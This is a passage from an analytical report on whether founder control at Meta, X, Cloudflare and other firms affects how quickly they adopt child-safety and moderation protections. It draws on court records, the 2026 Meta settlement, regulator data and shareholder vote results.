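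A survey of bad experiences does not measure how much worse off Instagram makes teenagers. Some would have been harassed elsewhere, and others gain friendships or support from using it. A much-quoted 2019 slide, which stated that Instagram worsened body image for one in three teenage girls, does not measure the overall effect either. Meta pointed out that the figure covered girls who already had body-image problems, and that on the other 11 issues in that research, more of the girls who struggled said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

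Independent research has found smaller average effects than the lawsuits might suggest. The US National Academies of Sciences reviewed the literature in 2023 and concluded that it did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the population, though it accepted that social media harms some individuals. In an experiment published in 2025, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid US adults to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. Deactivating Instagram improved users' emotional state by about 0.04 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th to roughly the 52nd percentile. The benefit was larger among women under 25, but the experiment included nobody under 18.

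A small average effect can hide serious harm to a minority of users. If Instagram made 2% of its users worse off by one standard deviation and left everyone else unaffected, the average effect would be 0.02 standard deviations. Among 30 million US teenagers, that 2% would be 600,000 people. Nobody has measured how the effect varies among users, so the records are better evidence of when Meta received warnings than of how many teenagers it harmed.

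### What shipped, and what came just before

In July 2021, Instagram made new accounts private by default for users under 16, so strangers could not see their posts without approval. It said that in testing, eight in ten young people kept the private setting when it was preselected. The school districts allege that Meta's staff recommended the change in 2019, and that its growth team estimated in 2020 that the change would reduce monthly teenage users by about 1.5 million a year.

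TikTok had already made accounts private for users aged 13 to 15 in January 2021, and a British code requiring strong default privacy for children was due to take full effect that September. Meta had also angered attorneys general and children's advocates by planning an Instagram for under-13s. That plan prompted the investigation behind the states' later lawsuit, according to Tech Policy Press' *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2023).

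Meta introduced Teen Accounts in September 2024. The accounts were private by default for new users under 18 and existing users under 16, limited who could message teenagers, and prompted users to leave after an hour. Users under 16 needed a parent's permission to loosen the settings. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) describes the accounts as the product of years of listening to parents and experts. The judge, however, cited an internal document that described such tools as part of a "public affairs strategy" aimed at parents. The tools could serve both purposes, and their value to teenagers doesn't depend on why Meta built them.

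| Change | Date | Earlier internal step | Decision traced to | Outside event before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional daily time reminder | August 2018 | Presentation on addiction, June 2018 | Not established | Public concern about excessive use |
| Temporary ban on surgery filters lifted | April 2020 | Proposal for a permanent ban, November 2019 | Zuckerberg | None apparent |
| Optional switch to hide likes | May 2021 | Recommendation to put Daisy into effect, October 2020 | Unnamed executives | Opposition to Instagram for under-13s |
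| New under-16 accounts private | July 2021 | Recommendation in 2019, as plaintiffs allege | Not established | TikTok's change; British code |
| Teen Accounts | September 2024 | Béjar's warning, October 2021 | Not established | States' lawsuit, October 2023; Senate passage of a child-safety bill, July 2024 |
| Enforced time limit, hidden likes and legal ban on surgery filters | Agreed August 2026 | Proposals from 2018 to 2020 | Settlement | Two verdicts in March; federal trial |

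Instagram introduced its protections for teenagers mostly around times of outside pressure. This timing fits the theory that founders respond late, but it also fits the theory that every profit-seeking company ignores harm to users until it becomes expensive. The timeline alone therefore does not distinguish between them.

### The 2026 trials and the settlement

Juries found against Meta on consecutive days in March 2026, first in New Mexico and then in Los Angeles, where YouTube lost too, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child. A judge upheld the verdict, and Meta appealed in July, as ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports. Six million dollars is a small sum for Meta, but thousands of similar claims were pending, and the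 verdict helped both sides estimate what those claims might be worth.

The largest case opened on 18 August 2026 in federal court in Oakland. Four states went first, alleging that Meta knew its products could hook children and lied about the danger (Ruwitch, 2026, *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off*). Mosseri and current and former employees testified in the first week, and lawyers expected to call Zuckerberg. Meta settled on 26 August, before he testified, without admitting wrongdoing.

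The main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories and is worth up to $17.1 billion. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, bringing the total to about $18 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Florida and New Mexico did not join, and New Mexico won a separate $25 billion privacy judgment against Meta in October.

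Meta's settlement sets a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram for users under 18 and blocks their use from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction. It also bans showing like counts to minors and offering them cosmetic-procedure filters, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta must answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. For comparison, Instagram told the Australian regulator that its median time for child abuse reports was almost nine hours in late 2024. An independent auditor will check compliance each year for five years.

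Meta said that it already blocked teenagers from cosmetic-surgery filters and was adding extreme makeup filters to the ban. It presented the agreement as a new industry standard and urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt it, arguing that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. The payments reflect this argument, since about $12.7 billion is firm and $5.3 billion depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits and making matching payments (Meta, 2026). If they join, Instagram's daily limit falls to one hour and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

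Reactions split over whether the states had gone too far or far enough. Jackson (2026) reports in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that some lawyers objected that the states had won concessions a court might have struck down as limits on free speech if a law had imposed them. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, called the deal imperfect but welcomed its default protections.

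Spread over ten years, the firm payments come to about $1.27 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Meta's shares closed up about 1% on the day, according to Newsday (2026). Investors may have expected a worse outcome at trial, or may have thought the limits on teenagers' use would cost little. Either way, ordinary shareholders did not react badly to the settlement, which weakens the idea that Meta had avoided these protections because investors would have punished it for adopting them.

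Meta settled with a teenage plaintiff during the second Los Angeles trial in late October, and Snap settled with two plaintiffs on 2 November, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

### Response times from three starting dates

For most of these protections, the records give three possible starting dates: the first written finding or proposal by staff, the first record of Zuckerberg's involvement, and the states' lawsuit in October 2023. The figures below are in months. For protections in the settlement, they cover the time up to the agreement, although users had to wait longer for the changes.

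| Protection and end date | From first staff document | From Zuckerberg's recorded involvement | From states' lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New under-16 accounts private, July 2021 | 19 to 30 | Not established | Acted before it |
| Default one-hour reminder, September 2024 | 75 | 65 | 11 |
| Likes hidden from minors, August 2026 | 70 | Not established | 34 |
| Surgery filters banned for minors, August 2026 | 81 | 76 | 34 |
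| Two-hour limit only a parent can lift, August 2026 | 98 | 88 | 34 |

The one-hour reminder came more than six years after the June 2018 presentation and less than one year after the states sued. Measuring the response time from the lawsuit would leave out more than five years.

The choice of end date matters just as much. The Daily Limit tool came two months after the June 2018 presentation, so counting it as the response gives a response time of two months. But the presentation probably came too late to have caused the tool, and a reminder that users can dismiss is a weak remedy. The longest response times come from using the strictest remedy as the end date. That arguably expects too much of a company in 2018, when nobody had shown that an enforced limit would help.

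The filter figure may be too long, because Meta already had a policy against teenagers using surgery filters when it settled. Massachusetts alleged that young users could still get them in October 2023, which would make the delay at least 47 months from Stewart's email. A single interval from knowledge to action also hides a reversal in this case, because the temporary ban protected users until Zuckerberg lifted it.

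### The same protections at other companies

A delay of several years is weak evidence about founder control unless other companies moved faster. The table shows when services introduced two protections that most eventually adopted: a default restricting who can see or contact a teenager, and tools that let a parent supervise a teenager's account. The defaults differ in detail, so gaps of a few months mean little.

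| Company and service | Control | Default limit on visibility or contact | Parental supervision of teenagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance (TikTok) | Probably founder-controlled | January 2021, ages 13 to 15 | April 2020 |
| Meta (Instagram) | Founder-controlled | July 2021, new accounts under 16 | March 2022 |
| Alphabet (YouTube) | Founder-controlled, jointly | August 2021, uploads by ages 13 to 17 | September 2024 |
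| Snap (Snapchat) | Founder-controlled | By 2021, messages from friends and phone contacts only | August 2022 |
| Discord | Private, not classified | October 2023, alerts and blurred images | July 2023 |
| Apple (iPhone) | Conventionally governed | September 2023, nude-image warnings for under-13s | September 2018 |

TikTok, Instagram and YouTube changed their defaults within seven months of one another, all shortly before the British code took full effect. Three companies with different founders are unlikely to have made these changes independently in so short a period, so the shared regulatory deadline is the better explanation. They introduced parental supervision much further apart. TikTok offered it first, Instagram second, and YouTube 53 months after TikTok. These dates are not evidence that Zuckerberg's unusually firm control made Meta slower than its rivals.

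The companies introduced default time limits in yet another order. YouTube turned on break and bedtime reminders for teenagers in August 2021, TikTok introduced a default 60-minute limit in March 2023, and Instagram added its one-hour reminder in September 2024. Instagram was 18 months behind TikTok, although its internal warnings about compulsive use were at least six years old by then.

Apple offers the only real comparison with a conventionally governed firm. In January 2018 two investors, the hedge fund Jana Partners and the California teachers' pension fund, publicly asked it to give parents better control over children's phone use. Apple answered that it already had new features planned, and it released Screen Time eight months later. The investors may have sped up the response, but Apple stood to lose little revenue by helping families limit phone use, because it sells phones and does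 not depend on advertising to their users. YouTube and Instagram also released optional time reminders in 2018, amid the same public debate, although no outside shareholder could have forced either to do so.

Apple was slower to make protection automatic. It introduced warnings about nude images in children's messages in December 2021, but parents had to turn them on until September 2023, and Apple did not make them the default for ages 13 to 17 until 2025. On that evidence, conventional governance did not prevent Apple from starting with a weak default.

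### How much of the delay was Zuckerberg's

The filter decision is the clearest case of delay caused by the founder. Executives in product, policy, communications and marketing supported a ban, and he personally overruled them in writing. Five months passed between Stewart's proposal and the founder's answer, but a temporary ban protected users during that time. The delay after 1 April 2020, up to 76 months, occurred because he rejected the ban and did not revisit that decision.

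Money is a poor explanation for that decision. Zuckerberg testified that teenagers account for less than 1% of Meta's revenue, and banning one kind of filter would have put only a small part of that at risk. Teenagers matter more to Meta's future, since they may stay for decades, and Shah expected a ban to reduce usage. But Zuckerberg's stated reason, then and six years later, was that the company should not stop people from altering their own pictures without strong proof of harm. A founder with a small equity stake bears only a small share of the financial loss from acting on such a conviction.

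A hired chief executive could have vetoed the proposal out of the same conviction. But at a conventionally governed firm, directors who later learned that the chief executive had canceled the meeting and rejected nearly unanimous advice could have reopened the question. Massachusetts' account of the decision does not describe any director considering the proposal. Meta's outside shareholders have filed child-safety proposals, but Zuckerberg has enough votes to defeat them. Founder control therefore probably did more to keep the policy in place than to produce it.

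The other delays look more like those of any large advertising business, because the pressures behind them don't depend on how many votes the founder has. Hiding likes reduced revenue. When a company limits time on its app, people see fewer advertisements, and if it acts alone it risks losing teenagers to competitors. Li's refusal to add staff was an ordinary budget decision, though the request had also gone to Zuckerberg. The school districts quote a witness who said Meta could not move as fast as it wanted on harmful recommendations because the area was "under-resourced".

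Those refusals still happened within budget priorities that Zuckerberg set, and the records show that he received warnings about well-being in 2019 and again in 2021. A chief executive who cared more about the problem could have funded more of the work. The warnings count against the theory that staff at founder-controlled firms keep bad news from the founder. The weak points were his response to the warnings and how little of the research the company built into the product.

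Court records cannot show how a conventionally governed social network would have handled the same warnings. The four companies in the school districts' case are all definitely or probably founder-controlled, and the plaintiffs accuse each of knowing about harms, failing to take reasonable care and giving no adequate warning. Twitter, which had no controlling founder, was not a defendant, so no comparable collection of its internal documents about teenagers has become public.

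## Decisions made by one person, and a platform that changed owners

Comparing Meta with Apple or Microsoft means comparing different products and financial stakes, whereas a platform that changes owners keeps its product and most of its users, at least at first. Twitter had one vote per share and no controlling shareholder until 27 October 2022, when Elon Musk bought it for $44 billion and took it private. Musk did not found Twitter, but he gained at least as much power over it as Mark Zuckerberg has over Meta.

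### Twitter's slow response to harassment before the sale

In February 2015 Twitter's chief executive, Dick Costolo, told staff in an internal message that the company was bad at dealing with abuse and had been "for years". The Verge published the message, which shows that he knew of the problem by then. Twitter let users mute chosen words in November 2016, 21 months after the message, and let everyone choose who could reply to their posts in August 2020, 66 months after it.

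Nobody appears to have vetoed these tools. Costolo blamed himself, and his successor, Jack Dorsey, also called safety a priority. But Twitter's user numbers had stalled, investors watched them closely, and suspending abusive accounts lowered them. The directors could have replaced either man for moving slowly on harassment, but they seem to have worried mainly about growth in those years. Their power to dismiss a chief executive therefore did little for the people being abused on Twitter.

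### What changed after October 2022

Musk acted much faster. On 28 October 2022 he tweeted that a new council with diverse viewpoints would meet before Twitter made any major content decision or restored any account. He restored Donald Trump's account on 19 November after a one-day poll of users, and on 25 November Twitter announced a general amnesty for suspended accounts. X Corp., as the company is now called, told the Australian regulator eSafety that it dissolved its existing advisory council that December and had not replaced it (*Basic Online Safety Expectations*, 2024). The company reinstated 6,103 accounts, which eSafety understands to be Australian, without giving any of them extra scrutiny, including 194 that Twitter had suspended for hateful conduct.

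eSafety also obtained figures from both sides of the sale. The staff numbers compare the day before Musk took over with 31 May 2023. The other rows compare the nine months before the sale with the seven months after it.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| All trust and safety staff, with contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
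| Content moderators, with contractors | 2,720 | 2,356 | −13% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |
| Median response to reports of hateful tweets | 10 hours | 12 hours | +20% |
| Median response to reports of hateful direct messages | 16 hours | 28 hours | +75% |
| Share of hate reports that Twitter upheld | 0.86% | 0.75% | −13% |

Musk cut engineers and policy staff far more deeply than moderators, which may be why responses to public tweets slowed by only two hours. The remaining moderators also had more work, because Twitter received about 23% more hate reports per day after the sale. Responses to direct messages slowed more. Twitter had no software to detect hate in them, so it relied entirely on user reports, and it identified only 18 hateful direct messages in the 16 months.

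Twitter rejected more than 99% of the hate reports it received both before and after its sale, and eSafety saw no significant difference in how the company treated reports. The sale therefore changed the company's rules and staffing much more than how it handled a typical complaint. X argues that removal is the wrong measure, because it now limits how far hateful posts spread. It told eSafety that posts it had labeled as hateful reached 81% fewer people than ordinary ones.

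In *X under Musk's leadership* (2025), outside researchers Hickey, Fessler and colleagues measured hate speech on the platform. They collected English-language posts from January 2022 to June 2023 that contained slurs, and used software to discard those that were not hostile. Of 100 remaining posts they sampled, 91 were clearly harmful. After the purchase, the weekly number of hateful posts was about 50% higher, and likes on them rose by 70%. A baseline sample of ordinary posts grew by only 8%, and its likes by 4%, so general growth cannot account for the increase. An earlier paper, *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023), also found a rise, but it followed hateful users for only a month before and after the sale.

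Hickey and colleagues do not attribute the increase to any policy at X, partly because it began shortly before Musk took over. Around the same time, some users left for rivals such as Mastodon, and most of the workforce resigned or lost their jobs. X also cut off the researchers' access to its data, which shrank their sample for 2023. Several other technology companies laid off safety staff that winter, but the paper compares X only with its own past. Comparing X with a similar platform over the same weeks would be a stronger test.

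Musk's policies cost the company money, though the debt from his takeover also strained it. He said in July 2023 that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. A hired chief executive who lost that much advertising revenue would probably have had to reverse course or leave. Musk could persist with a strategy he believed in, much as the theory of idiosyncratic vision predicts, but he used that freedom to moderate less.

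### The same owner under a regulator's deadline

X later promised faster reviews of user reports without a change of owner. In May 2026, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, accepted commitments from X on illegal hate and terrorist content (Ofcom, 2026). X promised to review reports from British users within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. It also promised to send Ofcom performance data every three months for a year.

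These targets still leave room for long waits. If X reviewed 85% of reports in 12 hours, the other 15% could take 92 hours on average, and X would still meet both targets. X also committed only to reviewing reported posts, not removing them. Good Law Project's *Ofcom to take action against X over illegal posts, following our complaint* (2026) overstates the commitment by describing it as forcing X to remove 85% of reported posts within 48 hours. The group's evidence to Ofcom was that X had removed only 3.3% of the posts and accounts of banned terrorist organizations and known terrorists that the group examined.

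X met the review targets in its first quarterly report, but Ofcom remained concerned about how well it removed illegal material, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X* adds that the same content seemed to be reappearing and that Ofcom planned to check X's numbers with its own tests. Ofcom is separately investigating X over illegal content, including sexualized images made with its chatbot Grok. Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, nonetheless told MPs that X "has changed", according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).

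Musk controlled X throughout, so his control cannot explain why reviews became faster in 2026. A regulator asked X for a specific number and got it, as the Australian regulator apparently did with Snap and Microsoft. Review speed was also the easiest number for X to improve without changing what the platform allows.

### Facebook's expensive year

In 2017 and 2018, by contrast, Zuckerberg used his freedom from shareholders to spend more on security. On 1 November 2017, eight weeks after Facebook disclosed that Russian operatives had bought political advertisements on it, he told investors that this spending would significantly reduce profits. "Protecting our community is more important than maximizing our profits," he said. Facebook planned to double its safety and security workforce to 20,000 within about a year, and exceeded that target.

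On 11 January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's main feed would favor posts from friends and family over those from businesses and publishers. He said he was making the change because research linked talking with people one knows to better well-being, and passive scrolling to worse. He warned that people would probably spend less time on the site. The shares fell 4.5% the next day. Related changes in late 2017, mainly showing fewer viral videos, had already cut use by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly 5%.

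Investors reacted more strongly on 26 July 2018, after Facebook told them that revenue growth would slow and that its operating margin would fall from 44% to the mid-30s over several years. The shares fell 19%, cutting the company's market value by about $119 billion, then the largest one-day loss of any US company. Zuckerberg's holding lost about $16 billion. Security spending was only one reason for the weaker forecast, along with new European privacy rules, exchange rates and a shift to a video format that earned less from advertising. The shares took about 18 months to recover, and Zuckerberg's position was never in doubt.

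Twitter had no controlling founder, but it also accepted a loss for the sake of safety that week, so this case is weaker evidence than it looks that control is what lets a founder do so. On 27 July 2018 Twitter reported a million fewer monthly users, partly because it was removing fake and abusive accounts, and its shares fell about 20%. Dorsey stayed in charge and kept the policy. The hedge fund Elliott did not try to remove him until 19 months later, and it complained mainly about growth and his divided attention between two companies. A conventional board could therefore tolerate a steep one-day fall in the share price, though perhaps not several years of poor performance.

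The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, from internal documents, that the 2018 ranking change rewarded posts that provoked angry arguments, because the new formula gave heavy weight to comments and reshares. Facebook's researchers proposed fixes, and the company adopted some for political and health content. But according to a 2020 internal memo, Zuckerberg did not want to extend one of them if it significantly reduced the interactions that the change was meant to raise. He could thus both impose an expensive remedy and keep its side effects in place. The Journal also reported that staff had worried about falling comments and posts before the change, so well-being may not have been the only motive. Facebook denied that it had made the change to boost use.

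### Cloudflare's removals

Cloudflare protects websites from attacks that flood them with traffic to knock them offline. Its co-founder Matthew Prince has run it since 2009, and the company has withdrawn that protection from notorious sites three times.

In August 2017 Cloudflare dropped the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site, four days after a deadly white supremacist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia. GoDaddy, a domain company with a hired chief executive, had dropped the site two days earlier, and Google had followed GoDaddy. In an email that Gizmodo obtained and reported in *Cloudflare is No Longer Protecting Neo-Nazi Site The Daily Stormer*, Cloudflare's co-founder and chief executive, Matthew Prince, told employees that the decision was his alone. He wrote that he had woken up "in a bad mood" and decided to keep someone off the internet, and that nobody should have that power. His public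 explanation, in *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer*, was that the site's operators had claimed Cloudflare secretly supported them. By his own account, then, an insult to the company finally moved him to act, after Cloudflare had protected the site for years.

Cloudflare next dropped the forum 8chan in August 2019, the day after a gunman killed shoppers in El Paso, Texas. Savov (2019) reports in *Cesspool of Hate* that the gunman allegedly drew inspiration from the forum's members. But the man who attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, had announced his plans on 8chan nearly five months earlier, in March.

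Cloudflare then tried to limit its own discretion. On 31 August 2022, during a campaign against the harassment forum Kiwi Farms, Prince and Starzak wrote in *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach* that ending security services over offensive content was "not a power Cloudflare should hold". Three days later Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms. In *Blocking Kiwifarms*, Prince cited an immediate threat to human life, said the danger was moving faster than the police, and insisted that the policy still stood. An exception for emergencies is defensible, but Cloudflare alone decided what counted as an emergency.

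Cloudflare lost almost no revenue from these decisions, since most of its customers pay nothing, but they set a precedent. Prince and Starzak write that after the first two removals, authoritarian governments made many more demands that Cloudflare drop human rights groups, often quoting its own justifications. Cloudflare did not reverse any of the three removals, but the Daily Stormer and 8chan came back online through other providers.

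Cloudflare is also an imperfect case of founder control. It was private and had venture capital investors in 2017, and it did not list until September 2019, so the first two removals show that a founder decided alone, but not that nobody could outvote him. Cloudflare's *Form 10-K/A* (2026) lists 34.4 million high-vote shares among 352 million total shares. At ten votes each, they carry about 52% of the votes with less than 10% of the equity, so the founders could lose their majority if they sold many of them.

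### Meta's 2025 reversal and the Oversight Board

On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would stop using independent fact-checkers in the United States and let users write corrections instead. He loosened the rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. Meta's software would now look mainly for illegal material and severe violations, and the company would rely on user complaints to find other violations. Facebook had started working with fact-checkers in December 2016, also at a time of political pressure.

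Meta usually consults staff and outside groups for months before changing such rules. The New York Times reported that this time Zuckerberg worked with a small circle for about six weeks. He acknowledged the trade-off, saying that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but would also wrongly remove fewer people's posts. Meta's figures for the following quarter showed both effects. Enforcement mistakes in the United States halved, while violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% of all content views to about 0.09%.

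Voting control protects a founder from shareholders but not from governments. Donald Trump threatened Zuckerberg with prison during the 2024 campaign, and Meta faced a federal antitrust trial in April 2025. When a reporter asked Trump whether the changes were a response to his threats, he answered, "Probably." Zuckerberg said he was returning to his long-standing belief in free expression, which fits his reasoning on cosmetic-surgery filters in 2020. Both explanations could be true. Either way, a founder who can make a change in six weeks is a convenient target for political pressure, because nobody else at the company has to agree.

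Zuckerberg had earlier set up a limit on his own power, the Oversight Board, which he proposed in 2018. It began taking cases in 2020, funded by Meta through a separate trust. Its rulings on individual posts and accounts bind the company. In May 2021 it ruled that Facebook could not suspend Trump indefinitely without a clear standard, and Facebook set a two-year term. Its advice on general policy does not bind Meta, so the Board could not suspend the January 2025 changes. In April 2025 it criticized Meta for announcing them "hastily" and without publishing any study of their effect on human rights.

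The Board has lasted longer than Musk's council, which never met, or Cloudflare's policy, which needed an exception within three days. A funded trust with written rules is harder to abandon than a commitment made in a tweet. But Zuckerberg chose which questions the Board could decide, so it restrains Meta in individual cases while he still controls the rules that give rise to them. An investor assessing a self-imposed limit should ask whether it covers the decisions the founder most wants to make alone, and whether he can change it without anyone's consent.

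### Apple's withdrawn scanning plan

Conventionally governed firms can also reverse decisions quickly. On 5 August 2021 Apple announced software that would check iPhone photos being uploaded to iCloud against fingerprints of known child abuse images. If an account passed a threshold of about 30 matches, Apple employees would review it and report confirmed abuse. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at one in a trillion per year.

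Security researchers and civil liberties groups objected that governments could demand that Apple use the same software to search for political material. Within two weeks, researchers had produced pairs of different images with the same fingerprint, and more than 90 organizations had asked Apple to drop the plan. Apple paused it on 3 September, 29 days after announcing it, and abandoned it in December 2022. It later argued that scanning everyone's private photos would create new vulnerabilities for data thieves to exploit.

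No account of the episode traces either decision to one person, and shareholders played no visible part. Apple's executives gave way to experts and customers, and a founder-controlled company could have done the same. In December 2024, victims of child abuse sued Apple, on behalf of potentially 2,680 people, for announcing the protection and never delivering it. Whether Apple's reversal was a failure depends on how one weighs undetected abuse images against everyone else's privacy. That is a harder question than whether to ban a cosmetic filter.

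### Does founder control widen the spread?

The episodes suggest that control by one person may change the range of outcomes more than the average. Suppose the personal views of four chief executives would lead one to spend $150 million more on safety than is best for the company, another to spend $50 million more, and the other two to underspend by the same amounts. If nobody can stop them, the average error is zero and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about $112 million. If a board limits each error to $50 million, the average is still zero, but the standard deviation falls to $50 million.

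The result depends on the board correcting both overspending and underspending. A board that stops overspending but ignores underspending would leave errors of +50, +50, −50 and −150, an average of −25. Founder control would then raise average spending on safety as well as widen the spread. Twitter's years of delay on harassment are consistent with such a board, but its acceptance of a 20% fall in its share price in 2018 is not.

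| Episode | Who decided | How long it took | Cost to the company | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's harassment tools | Two chief executives and their teams | 21 to 66 months from Costolo's message | Small, with some risk to user numbers | Yes |
| Facebook's security spending | Zuckerberg | 8 weeks from disclosure of the Russian advertisements | Part of a 19% fall in the shares | For several years |
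| Facebook's ranking change | Zuckerberg | Not established | 4.5% fall in the shares | In altered form |
| Cloudflare drops the Daily Stormer | Prince | 4 days from the rally | More government demands | Yes, but the site returned |
| Cloudflare drops 8chan | Prince | 1 day from El Paso; nearly 5 months from Christchurch | More government demands | Yes, but the site returned |
| Cloudflare drops Kiwi Farms | Prince | About 2 weeks from the start of the campaign | An exception to a 3-day-old policy | Yes |
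| Apple's photo scanning | Apple's executives | 29 days to pause, 16 months to cancel | Lawsuit by abuse victims | No, it never launched |
| Twitter's account amnesty | Musk | 28 days from the promise of a council | Part of a fall by half in advertising revenue | Yes |
| Meta's looser moderation | Zuckerberg | About 6 weeks | Little that investors could see | In force a year later |

When one person made the decision, it took days or weeks once he turned to the question. Some of these decisions gave users more protection and others gave them less, so they show no clear average effect. Zuckerberg made both kinds. Among the conventionally governed firms, Twitter moved slowly in one direction, and Apple made a bold plan that it soon withdrew.

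This is weak support for the proposition, because reporters cover dramatic decisions by famous founders and rarely cover a founder's choice to leave a policy alone. Apple also reversed course within 29 days, so speed of reversal doesn't separate the two kinds of company. A more informative difference is that Apple withdrew a plan that had never taken effect, whereas Musk and Zuckerberg dismantled protections that users already had.

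A fair test would choose the harms first, then record every change each company made on them, including the dull ones. Several findings would count against the proposition:

- Conventionally governed firms dismantle working protections as often as founder-controlled ones.
- Response times vary as much among conventionally governed firms as among founder-controlled ones handling the same harm.
- Most companies move in the same direction after a founder gains or gives up control, which would mean that control shifts the average.
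- A founder's decisions stay close to those of rival companies even when he disagrees with them and following them is expensive.

There are again too few companies. If founder control doubled the standard deviation of response times, a study would need nearly 20 companies of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, and the industry has far fewer. Counting many decisions within each company would help, but few companies publish the detailed records this requires. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Social media platforms resist U.K. safety disclosures* that Meta, TikTok and X are challenging Ofcom's requests for detailed moderation figures of this kind.

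## Shareholder votes and shareholder lawsuits

Several arguments about founder control rest on a guess about what outside shareholders would do if the founder could not outvote them. His control prevents safer products if those shareholders would press for them, but it matters much less to users if they would leave the products alone. Meta's shareholders vote on product harms every year. Mark Zuckerberg's votes decide the result, but subtracting them shows fairly well what the other shareholders wanted. Those shareholders can also sue, and a majority of the votes counts for less in court.

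### How a shareholder proposal works

A shareholder proposal is a request that a shareholder puts to a vote of all shareholders at a US company's annual meeting. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, requires companies to print qualifying proposals in their proxy statements. Under rules the SEC adopted in 2020, a shareholder must have held at least $2,000 of stock for three years, $15,000 for two or $25,000 for one. The proposal and its supporting argument can total up to 500 words. The board prints a reply, which almost always recommends voting against the proposal.

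State law puts directors in charge of the business, so most shareholder proposals do not bind them and typically ask for a report or a new policy. A board can ignore a proposal that wins, but at a conventionally governed firm the directors face the same shareholders at the next election. Meta's directors need only Zuckerberg's votes to keep their seats.

### Subtracting the controller's votes

A published vote total at a controlled company mostly reflects what the controller did. Suppose that shareholders cast *V* votes on a proposal and that the controller cast a fraction *c* of them, all against. If a fraction *p* of all the votes went in favor, then *pV* votes came from outside shareholders, who cast (1 − *c*)*V* votes altogether. Support among them was therefore

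outside support = *p* / (1 − *c*)

When the controller votes in favor, as he does for the board's nominees, his votes must also be subtracted from the numerator, which gives (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

At Meta's 2026 meeting on 27 May, 26.5% of the votes favored one vote per share and 3.4% favored a report on tying executives' pay to child safety, calculated from the totals in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Zuckerberg has about 61% of Meta's votes. With that share, the formula gives outside support of 68% for one vote per share and 9% for the pay report.

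Both figures are too low because they set *c* at 0.61, Zuckerberg's share of all the votes that exist. The correct value is his share of the votes cast, which is higher because many other holders did not vote. Shareholders cast 4,960 million votes for or against equal voting, and his 3,419 million made up 69% of them. With *c* at 0.69, outside support comes to 85% for equal voting and 11% for the pay report. *Meta AGM Results* gets the same answers by subtracting his votes directly.

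Meta does not disclose how Zuckerberg voted, but he almost certainly voted against equal voting. He has more than twice as many votes as the 1,313 million cast in favor and the 8 million abstentions combined.

The size of the correction depends on turnout. If the controller holds a fraction *v* of all votes and always uses them, and the other holders cast a fraction *t* of theirs, then

*c* = *v* / (*v* + (1 − *v*)*t*)

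The table keeps the two published results and Zuckerberg's 60.8% of the votes fixed, and changes only the turnout of everyone else.

| Outside votes cast | Zuckerberg's share of votes cast | Outside support for equal votes | Outside support for the child-safety pay report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 61% | 68% | 9% |
| 80% | 66% | 78% | 10% |
| 70%, close to the real figure | 69% | 85% | 11% |
| 60% | 72% | 95% | 12% |

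Some of the missing votes belong to people who hold shares through a broker and gave no voting instructions. Brokers may vote such shares on routine matters, such as the choice of auditor, but not on shareholder proposals. In May, 213 million votes were missing for this reason.

Excluding other insiders' votes changes these results little. Zuckerberg owns almost all the ten-vote shares. Excluding the rest, which carry about 4 million votes, raises outside support for the equal-voting proposal from 85.2% to 85.4% and leaves support for the child-safety proposal at 11.1%. Directors and employees also own one-vote shares, which Meta does not report separately from the public's. If they had cast another 50 million votes against both proposals, support among everyone else would be 88% for equal voting and 11.5% for child safety.

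### What the other shareholders wanted

| Shareholder proposal, May 2026 | Support among all votes | Support without Zuckerberg's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Annual vote on executive pay | 27.1% | 87.3% |
| One vote per share | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Vote results published by share class | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| Report on oversight of data used for AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Report on climate commitments | 6.9% | 22.3% |
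| Report on antisemitism and hate on its platforms | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Report on human rights checks | 4.2% | 13.6% |
| Report on tying executive pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11.1% |

A tenth proposal, about the company's use of visas for skilled foreign workers, got less than 1% on either count. The other shareholders backed all three proposals that would have given them more power or information about voting, and rejected every proposal about harm to users or the public. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta*, which includes the text of the 2026 equal-vote proposal, puts outside support for the same request in 2025 at 88%.

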